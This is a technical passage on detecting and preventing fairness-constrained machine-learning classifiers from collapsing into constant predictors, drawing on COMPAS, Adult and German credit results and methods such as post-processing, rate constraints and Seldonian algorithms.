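The gap in overall error between groups can also help reveal a collapsed classifier. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 fairness methods on eight tasks. One method, which tries to hide group membership from the classifier, had an average rank of 2 or 3 on three parity gaps that a constant classifier reduces to zero, but 15 on the gap in overall error and 16 on balanced accuracy. Nearly constant classifiers would produce this pattern, although the rankings don't prove that the method produced such classifiers.

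### Accuracy against the best constant

The next check is to compare the classifier's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common class. In the bank marketing dataset that Chen and colleagues used, that class makes up 87.3% of the records, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would do worse than this baseline.

Researchers seldom compare their fairness methods with a constant classifier, which predicts the same class for everyone. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, covers 308 publications that compared a fairness method with at least one alternative. Of these, 254 used the original model as a baseline, 13 used random baselines, and only four used a constant classifier. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) follows the better practice of plotting the accuracy of always predicting the more common class beside its own results.

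The evaluator should calculate trivial accuracy, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, on the test data. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) used German credit records in which 69.8% of people in the training set and 71.0% in the test set had good credit. Its fair decision tree was right for 72.0% of the test set, which is 1.0 percentage point above trivial accuracy. Using the training figure would make that lead appear to be 2.2 points.

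How large a lead is large enough? Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, needed a rule for this when they trained image networks to satisfy demographic parity. They used 12 penalty weights for each of 72 pairs of attributes, such as whether a person was smiling and whether the person was young. Because a large weight can produce a nearly constant classifier, they discarded every model that failed to reach

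$$\text{trivial accuracy} + 0.25\times(\text{unconstrained accuracy} - \text{trivial accuracy})$$

For COMPAS, the threshold is $0.53 + 0.25\times(0.668-0.53)$, or about 0.56. A classifier at this threshold is as accurate as one that uses the unconstrained model for a random quarter of defendants and predicts "won't reoffend" for everyone else. This threshold is reasonable for keeping broken models out of an experiment, but it would be a very low standard for a court.

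The choice of a quarter is also arbitrary. A tenth would put the COMPAS threshold at about 54%, and a half at 60%. The constrained classifiers of Zafar and colleagues pass at all three fractions. Jiang and Nachum's multiplier method kept between 12% and 28% of its lead, so it passes at a tenth and fails at a half. Whether it passes at a quarter depends on the trivial accuracy, which they didn't report. An evaluator can avoid having to defend a fraction by publishing the share of the lead that the classifier kept.

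Small test sets make any such threshold unreliable. The German credit test set has only 200 people. An ordinary random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) beat the constant classifier by 5.5 points, or 11 people, so a quarter of that lead is fewer than three people.

Chen and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, Fairea, that accounts for the parity gap. It replaces a random 10% of the unconstrained model's predictions with the more common class, then 20%, and so on to 100%. This crude procedure gradually closes the gap but lowers accuracy, so a fairness method should at least be more accurate than Fairea at the same gap. The best of the 17 methods beat this baseline in 77% of cases and the worst in 13%.

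The same calculation can be done for the COMPAS results. Random replacement could shrink the total gap in Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained classifier from 48 points to 14, but accuracy would fall to about 57%. Their constrained training reached the same 14-point gap with 66% accuracy. Jiang and Nachum's multiplier method cut its violation from 24 points to 6, with 57% accuracy. Replacing three-quarters of the unconstrained predictions at random would have cut the violation equally, with 57% to 59% accuracy.

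### Balanced accuracy

Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, argue against using ordinary accuracy when one class is much more common than the other. On the Adult dataset, a classifier that always predicts low income is right 75.2% of the time and has no parity gap, so it looks accurate and fair despite being useless. They instead report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each combination of group and class and gives a constant classifier only 50%.

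The choice of measure also affects which models researchers select. Jung and colleagues picked the model with the smallest parity gap among those with at least 95% of the unconstrained model's accuracy. With ordinary accuracy, that rule could select a constant classifier on the bank data unless the unconstrained model exceeded 92% accuracy. With balanced accuracy, a constant classifier could pass only if the unconstrained model scored below about 53% and so was nearly useless itself.

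Balanced accuracy can even reveal a near-collapse in a paper that doesn't report how many people the classifier labelled positive. If $a$ is accuracy, $b$ is balanced accuracy averaged over the two classes, and $p$ is the base rate, then

$$TPR = \frac{a-2(1-p)\,b}{2p-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad FPR = 1+TPR-2b$$

as long as $p$ isn't one half. On German credit, the fair tree of Ranzato and colleagues had an accuracy of 72.0% and a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. These figures imply that it labelled about 97% of people good credit risks. The tree had only two leaves, so it made a single split.

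Ranzato and colleagues' fair tree looks much better on Adult, with 80.8% accuracy against 75.4% for a constant classifier. It kept nearly three-quarters of the random forest's lead over the constant. But its balanced accuracy was 61.9%, which implies that it found only about a quarter of the high earners. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are medians over 1,000 runs. The tree was trained for individual fairness, which requires the same label for similar people, rather than for equal error rates, but a constant classifier satisfies individual fairness perfectly too.

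In a more extreme invented case, 600 of 2,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are high earners. A classifier trained with a fairness penalty identifies only the most obvious high earners, 60 men and 10 women, and makes no false positives.

| | Unconstrained | Partly collapsed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners found | 420 of 700 | 70 of 700 | 0 of 700 |
| Low earners labelled high | 170 of 2,300 | 0 of 2,300 | 0 of 2,300 |
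| Share labelled high | 19.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 79.0% | 76.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.3% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The partly collapsed classifier has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0% for both sexes, so there is no parity gap. Its PPV is 100%. It also passes the one-quarter rule, which sets a threshold of 78.8%. It fails when the same rule is applied to balanced accuracy, because its balanced accuracy is 55% and the threshold is 56.6%.

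Low balanced accuracy doesn't prove that training went wrong. A bank that loses far more from a bad loan than from a missed customer may want a classifier cautious enough to score poorly on this measure. Balanced accuracy also gives small and large groups equal weight, so, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, it may understate performance in the large groups and hide a loss of accuracy there.

### The spread of predicted scores

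A classifier can give everyone the same label because its scores are all nearly equal, or because they vary widely but stay on one side of the cutoff. A histogram of the scores for each group distinguishes these cases. If the scores run from 5% to 45% and the cutoff is 50%, a lower cutoff would produce both labels.

Scores with a narrow spread can still rank people usefully. When a penalty pulled every COMPAS prediction towards 47% in the earlier example, nobody reached the cutoff, but the defendants stayed in the same order of risk. The evaluator should also check the AUC, which depends only on that order. An AUC near 0.5 means the scores rank truly positive people above truly negative ones only about half the time, however widely the scores vary.

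Mohamed and Schuller (2022), in *Normalise for Fairness*, used a similar check on models that predict a number instead of a class. The models rated people's personalities and suitability for an interview from 15-second videos. Giving everybody the average rating scored 88.15% on their accuracy measure, compared with nearly 92% for an ordinary model. They counted a model as competent only if it scored higher than this constant prediction and its predictions had little correlation with sex or race.

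None of the models that Mohamed and Schuller trained adversarially met both conditions. They inferred from the very poor performance of some models that these were most likely predicting almost the same value for everyone, which they called "fair but useless". Calculating the standard deviation of the predictions would have tested this directly.

### What a hidden layer still contains

If the classifier is a neural network, the evaluator can also test whether the hidden layer has lost the information about outcomes or only the last step fails to use it. The evaluator freezes the network, records its hidden-layer values for each person, and trains a new model to predict the outcome from those values. A University of Toronto assignment suggests this test to students trying to show a collapse in Adel and colleagues' network on COMPAS. If no new model can predict reoffending from the hidden-layer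 values, the layer has probably lost the relevant information. Otherwise, the fault lies after that layer and may be easier to repair.

The model has to be newly trained because one trained alongside the network can miss information that the hidden layer contains. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) describes a network trained on COMPAS to predict reoffending while hiding the protected characteristic from an adversary trained with it. The adversary's AUC for predicting that characteristic was 0.44, worse than guessing, but a new one-layer model trained on the same hidden values reached 0.92. The experiment tested only for group membership, but a network's own outcome predictions could be just as misleading about what its hidden layer contains.

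Lohaus and colleagues (2022) also trained logistic regressions on the frozen last layer to predict group membership. In 71 of their 72 pairs of attributes, a higher fairness penalty tended to make the group easier to predict. The models left after they screened out the nearly constant ones seemed to approach parity by separating the groups more clearly and treating them differently, not by discarding information about them.

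A new model trained to predict outcomes from the classifier's hidden layer can fail because it is too simple. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* addresses this problem by trying adversaries with zero to three hidden layers. An evaluator could do the same with models that predict outcomes, testing them on new people and comparing the results with those of a model trained on the original features. Even if one of them succeeds, the classifier isn't necessarily useful, because a court would receive its labels and not its hidden layer. The test also doesn't apply to logistic regression, which has no hidden layer.

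### Whether the collapse was avoidable

An evaluator can test whether a collapse was avoidable by training a classifier on the same data without a fairness constraint, adjusting its predictions with the method of Hardt and colleagues, and comparing it with the collapsed classifier on the same test set. The collapse was avoidable if the adjusted classifier meets the required tolerance and is clearly more accurate than predicting the same class for everyone. By this test, a full collapse on COMPAS would be avoidable at any tolerance that Zafar and colleagues' adjusted classifier meets.

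The adjustment has to start from the unconstrained classifier. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) notes that the method needs some predictions of every class in each group. A constant classifier predicts only one class, so adjusting it can't produce anything better than guessing.

There is good evidence that this comparison is demanding. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, evaluated thousands of models on several tabular data sets. They adjusted the most accurate model to different tolerances, and no other method they evaluated gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness.

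Cruz and Hardt also warn that such comparisons often use different underlying models or allow different parity gaps. An adjusted random forest, for example, may perform better than a constrained logistic regression simply because the forest is a better model. To separate these effects, they use "unprocessing", which roughly reverses the adjustment so they can compare the underlying models without the constraint.

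In a 2022 experiment, Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which celebrities people had labelled attractive, with a penalty for departing from demographic parity between men and women. None of the 12 penalty weights brought the gap much below 10 points, but separate cutoffs for men and women almost closed it, so the obstacle was training. At gaps that both methods could reach, their accuracy was similar.

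Separate cutoffs require knowing each person's group, as does Hardt and colleagues' adjustment. If the collapsed classifier didn't have that information, an adjusted classifier that performs better shows only that the collapse was avoidable with it. Knowing the group can make an enormous difference, as in van Rooyen's example of noise that falls on only one group.

An adjusted classifier may do no better than a constant because the unconstrained model was weak, so this result doesn't prove that the collapse was unavoidable. Before blaming the constraint, the evaluator should try the most accurate model available and adjust its scores instead of its yes-or-no labels.

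## Ways to keep a constrained classifier useful

How to fix a collapsed classifier depends on why it collapsed. If a better classifier satisfies the parity rule but training didn't find it, the developer can look for it another way, often by adjusting a model after training. If no classifier that satisfies the rule does better than predicting one class for everyone, the developer has to loosen the rule, replace it or go without a classifier.

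### Minimum standards for accuracy

The most direct remedy is to make usefulness one of the constraints. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, show how to train under any set of "rate constraints", which limit how often a classifier makes positive or negative predictions for chosen sets of people. Limits on parity gaps fit this form, and so does a minimum true positive rate (TPR), so a developer can require both:

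$$\text{minimise error}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\text{FPR gap}|\le\epsilon,\quad |\text{FNR gap}|\le\epsilon,\quad TPR_g\ge\tau\ \text{ in every group } g$$

Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties because a constraint keeps its meaning when others are added, whereas penalty weights can interact unpredictably. For example, a requirement to find 80% of positive cases in India means the same thing whether the model has one other constraint or a hundred.

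A minimum TPR rules out predicting "nobody reoffends", but "everybody reoffends" has a TPR of 100% and passes. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) discusses the geometric mean of the TPR and the true negative rate, which is zero for both predictions, so requiring a minimum value excludes both. For a classifier that labels a random share $r$ of people positive, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. This is never more than 0.5, so the minimum must be above 0.5 to exclude random guessing too. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) proves that random labels come close to demographic parity and notes that their accuracy is not guaranteed. A simpler test is to require TPR minus FPR to be well above zero, since the difference is zero for every classifier that ignores the facts about each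 person.

A floor of this kind helps the developer notice a collapsed classifier, though it can't make a better one possible. Under equalized odds alone, training can satisfy the constraint by collapsing, and the multiplier then stops growing. With a floor, a collapsed classifier violates a constraint, so the multiplier on that constraint keeps rising and pushes training towards a better classifier if one exists. Sometimes none does. For example, someone who has only the COMPAS label can't get TPR minus FPR above about 0.24 under equalized odds, so a floor of 0.30 would leave the problem with no solution, and the rising multiplier would alert the developer.

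The developer has to choose the floor, and a classifier that meets it in training may miss it later. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) warn that a classifier will usually violate such constraints slightly on new data. They fit the classifier on one part of the data and set the constraints' multipliers on another. The constraints held better in their experiments, but splitting the data leaves fewer examples for fitting.

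### Tolerating a small gap

A tolerance helps when requiring exact equality caused the collapse, though it may help very little. In the 800-person example adapted from Pinzón and colleagues, no classifier that satisfied equal opportunity was more accurate than labelling everyone positive, which was right 65% of the time. If the developer allows a 10-point gap in TPR between the groups, about 47 of the 300 people in Group 0 whose feature is "No" can get negative labels. This corrects 26 mistakes and adds 21, so accuracy rises to 65.6%. The classifier is no longer constant, but it still labels 94% of people positive. Its TPR is only five points above its FPR, so a tolerance works best alongside a floor.

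It also matters whether the tolerance limits a difference or a ratio. If a classifier labels 2% of one group and 1% of another positive, the difference is one percentage point, which most tolerances would allow. The ratio is 50%, which would fail the "80% rule" found in some US laws. A classifier that rarely predicts "positive" can't pass a ratio test just by making fewer positive predictions. But it can pass by labelling nearly everyone positive, and if it labels nobody positive, the ratio is undefined.

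Researchers disagree about tolerances. Barthakur and Chamon prefer exact parity because the effect of a given tolerance is hard to predict. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) includes a tolerance for each group, and its theory requires that some classifier satisfy every constraint by a margin. When all the constraints concern parity, a constant classifier meets this condition for any tolerance above zero, so meeting it is not evidence that a useful classifier exists.

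### The fairest of the accurate models

A developer can also enforce a minimum accuracy when choosing among trained models. Donini and colleagues did this in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018). Their rule has three steps:

1. Train a model at each combination of settings and find the highest accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on data held out from training.
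2. Keep every combination that reaches at least 90% of that accuracy.
3. From this shortlist, choose the one with the smallest gap in TPR.

Shortlisting only models above an accuracy threshold prevents a developer from picking a collapsed model just because its gap is zero, provided the constant classifier falls below the threshold. It does on COMPAS, where the most accurate linear model without the protected characteristic scored 73%, so the threshold was about 66%, far above the accuracy of a constant classifier.

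On Adult, the corresponding linear model scored 78%, which puts the threshold at 70%. Predicting a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time, so it would be shortlisted and then selected. Donini and colleagues' constrained linear model on Adult had a gap of one point and an accuracy of 75%, no better than a constant prediction. Using balanced accuracy would prevent this, as it does in Jung and colleagues' similar rule.

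The rule also can't yield a fair model if none of the candidates is fair. When Donini and colleagues applied it to ordinary linear models, the gap in true positive rates fell only from 13 points to 12 on COMPAS and from 10 to 9 on Adult. Adding their fairness constraint cut the gap to 7 points on COMPAS and 1 point on Adult.

Lohaus and colleagues found that selection rules like this tended to make the methods they tested fairer. They object that such rules make it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness.

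### Searching for the penalty weight that gives parity

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues that ended near the constant classifier on Adult, looks for a penalty weight that gives parity by repeatedly halving a range of weights. It first trains classifiers at weights of 0 and 1, whose parity gaps must have opposite signs. Ten rounds of halving narrow the range to about 0.001. The search takes twelve training runs, which require little compute for a small model but a lot for a large one.

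The search relies on the gap changing continuously with the weight. Lohaus and colleagues prove that it does under several conditions, mainly that the training objective is strongly convex. Such an objective has a single lowest point, which moves gradually as the weight changes. This rules out the sudden jump from a useful classifier to a constant one that a fixed penalty can cause. Neural networks generally don't have convex objectives, so the proof doesn't cover them.

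The guarantee covers fairness but not accuracy. If the gap crosses zero at several weights, the search returns one of them without comparing the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

Lohaus and colleagues prove that, among classifiers that compare each new person with known examples, an accurate and nearly fair one exists if two conditions hold. People with the same outcome must be more similar, on average, than people with different outcomes, and the margin between the two must not depend on the group. The proof does not show that SearchFair will find such a classifier, so a developer should compare SearchFair's classifier with one that predicts the same class for everyone. If it does no better, the developer should try other features or another type of model.

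### Separate cutoffs and coin tosses

A developer can avoid most failures of constrained training by training a model for accuracy alone and adjusting it afterward. For equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues find the pairs of error rates that both groups can reach, choose the pair with the lowest expected cost, and then set two score cutoffs in each group. People below the lower cutoff get a negative label, people above the upper cutoff get a positive label, and those in between get a positive label with a fixed probability.

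If the starting model gives only yes-or-no answers, the only unknowns are four probabilities of assigning a positive label, one for each answer in each of the two groups. A standard linear program finds the best values, so the result is a constant classifier only if no better one is available.

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, show why randomization matters. Their example, scaled up to 800 people, has two groups of 400. Everyone in the first group looks identical to the classifier, and 300 of them are positive. The second group has 200 people of one type, half of them positive, and 200 of another type, none positive.

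Without randomness, the classifier must give everyone in the first group the same label, and demographic parity then requires it to give that label to everyone in the second group too. Either label is correct for 50% of people. If the classifier labels a random half of the first group positive, along with everyone of the first type in the second group, it satisfies demographic parity and is correct for 62.5% of people. Without randomness, allowing the groups' positive rates to differ would help only if the allowed gap were at least 50 percentage points.

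Randomizing predictions doesn't help under equalized odds in this example. Nothing distinguishes positive from negative people in the first group, so its FPR must equal its TPR. Equalized odds requires the same rates in the second group, which keeps accuracy at 50%. Equal opportunity allows 75% accuracy without randomness. The classifier labels the whole first group and the first type in the second group positive, which gives both groups a TPR of 100%.

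Most of the recent methods covered here also adjust a finished model. The method of Chzhen and colleagues works with any existing classifier and can combine fairness with other requirements, such as a limit on how many past decisions a new model may change. Sakata and Fukuchi emphasise that an organisation may have to meet a stricter fairness standard after a model is in use, when retraining could be too expensive.

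The usual argument against adjustment is that constrained training can do better in theory. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, reply that such cases seem to be rare in real data, citing experiments by Cruz and Hardt. Their method can be used without knowing a person's group. It estimates the probability that the person belongs to each group and uses those estimates to set the "fairness cost" it adds to each possible label.

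### Mixing several trained models

When constrained training alternates between classifiers, a developer can keep several and pick one at random for each prediction. Cotter and colleagues make such mixtures more reliable and much smaller.

One training method uses a smooth surrogate for the error-rate constraint only to calculate how the model's weights should change, and updates the penalty multipliers from the actual error counts. The penalty therefore keeps rising if a model satisfies the surrogate while its actual error rates stay unequal.

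Training may produce hundreds of classifiers, but Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture needs at most one more classifier than there are constraints. Suppose a developer can mix the four classifiers compared earlier and wants the lowest error on COMPAS with a total gap of at most 0.10. The best mixture uses the constrained classifier two-thirds of the time and the adjusted classifier one-third of the time. It has a gap of 0.10 and an error of 34.4%, and it never uses the constant classifier.

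For organisations that can't use random predictions, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* suggests fixing the multipliers at their final values and training one last classifier. It notes that this may lower accuracy or break the fairness constraint slightly. The loss could be much larger when the multiplier settles near a break-even weight, because the last classifier could then predict one class for everyone.

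### Objections to using group membership

With separate cutoffs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers from basing decisions on such characteristics, a practice lawyers call disparate treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) write in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the legal status of group-specific cutoffs meant to reduce inequality was debated.

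One popular compromise is to use group membership in training but hide it from the finished classifier. Lipton and colleagues argue that this often has the same effect as letting the classifier use group membership, but less openly and less well. In their simulated hiring data, employers had chosen people only by work experience, and women had less of it. A classifier trained to hire men and women at equal rates, but not given sex as an input, used hair length instead. It rejected some experienced women with short hair and hired some less experienced men with long hair, and accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

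Researchers saw a milder version of this problem with real applications to a master's programme, after they relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected in the training data. The fairness constraint changed 43 predicted admissions to rejections, including those of five women.

Hiding group membership from a classifier can also contribute to a collapse. Lipton and colleagues note that if the remaining features contain no information about group membership, a classifier with unequal selection rates can reach parity only through a trivial solution such as accepting everyone or nobody. On credit card data, the hidden-group method slightly worsened parity and lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%, below the roughly 78% achieved by predicting that nobody defaults. Using a separate cutoff for each group achieved full parity at the same 74% accuracy.

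### Objections to chance

One objection to random decisions is that a rejected applicant who applies again with the same record may be accepted. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) also argues that the people who receive random labels are chosen by chance, and are not necessarily the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two-cutoff adjustment of credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had.

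Small and colleagues replace the flat probability between the two cutoffs with a curve that rises with the score, so a better score improves a person's chances, although the decisions are still random. On the credit data and COMPAS, this preserved both accuracy and equalized odds while treating people with similar scores more alike.

Removing a classifier's randomness can increase the differences in how it treats similar people. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that one method for doing this typically gives similar people very different predictions.

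### Improving results for the worst-off group

A developer can drop equality as the goal and minimise the error of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \text{error}_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. Cotter and colleagues show how to train for this with constraints. The developer minimises a number $\xi$ while requiring every group's error to be no higher than $\xi$.

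Levelling down, or making predictions worse for the better-off group, can't improve this score. In the 800-person example, labelling everyone positive is wrong for 47.5% of Group 0 and 22.5% of Group 1. The unconstrained classifier scores better because it is wrong for 40% and 22.5%, whereas equal opportunity would have forced it to label everyone positive. But the unconstrained classifier leaves the 64-point gap in true positive rates in place.

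A classifier that predicts one class for everyone can still score best, depending on which error the developer chooses. The table gives the error rate for the worse-off group on COMPAS, based on figures from Zafar and colleagues.

| Rate to minimise | Unconstrained | "Nobody reoffends" | "Everybody reoffends" | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 34% | 52% | 61% | 50% |
| FPR | 35% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
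| FNR | 61% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Larger of FPR and FNR | 61% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Comparing classifiers by overall error favours the useful one over a constant classifier, which predicts the same class for everyone. Looking only at the false positive rate or only at the false negative rate favours a constant classifier, because one constant has a false positive rate of zero and the other has a false negative rate of zero. Using the larger of the two rates rules out both constants, but it ranks a coin toss, at 50%, above the unconstrained classifier, which misses 61% of white reoffenders. Adjusting COMPAS's own labels does better than a coin toss on this measure, because it can bring both error rates to about 38% in each group.

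A constant classifier can also tie with a more accurate one when they are compared on the overall error of the worst group. Suppose 40% of one group is positive and no feature predicts which members are, while 30% of another group is positive and a classifier can identify them perfectly. Labeling everyone negative gives a worst-group error of 40%, and so does labeling the first group negative and the second group correctly. A developer can break the tie by choosing the classifier with the lower average error. Under equalized odds, no classifier could do better than the constant in this example.

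### Declining to return a classifier

Some algorithms return nothing unless a classifier passes a test. Thomas and colleagues set out this approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) and called such methods Seldonian algorithms. The developer states the limits on the classifier's behaviour and the acceptable probability of breaking each one. The algorithm then works in three steps:

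1. Divide the data into two parts and use the first to choose a candidate classifier.
2. On the second part, calculate a cautious upper estimate of how far the candidate might exceed each limit.
3. Return the candidate if every estimate is within its limit, and otherwise report "no solution found".

If the only limits concern parity, this test favours constant classifiers. Suppose the limit on the FPR gap is 5 points, and the second part of the data includes 400 people in each group who didn't reoffend. A useful classifier has measured FPRs of 25% and 26%. Allowing for sampling error, a standard 95% upper estimate of the gap is about 6 points, so the classifier fails. A classifier that predicts nobody will reoffend has no false positives in either group, and because its results don't vary, the same formula gives an upper estimate of zero. The algorithm could therefore return a constant classifier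 when it should report that it found no solution.

The developer can keep the algorithm from returning a constant classifier by adding a test of usefulness, such as at least 60% accuracy on COMPAS. Hardt and colleagues' adjusted classifier scored 64.5%. If the test data included 1,000 people, the 95% lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality would be 60.6%, which passes. With only 200 people it would be about 56%, and the algorithm would not return the classifier. A constant classifier with 53% accuracy would almost certainly fail with either sample size. However, an organisation with little data will often get no classifier and have to keep its existing practice, which may be no fairer.

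Chzhen and colleagues instead let a classifier decline individual cases, which could then go to a person. One version limits the share of people who get a wrong answer and minimises the number of cases declined. On COMPAS, a classifier that predicts nobody reoffends would have to decline about 36% of defendants at random to meet a 30% limit. The adjusted classifier could meet the same limit by declining about 15% at random, and fewer if it declined the most uncertain cases first.
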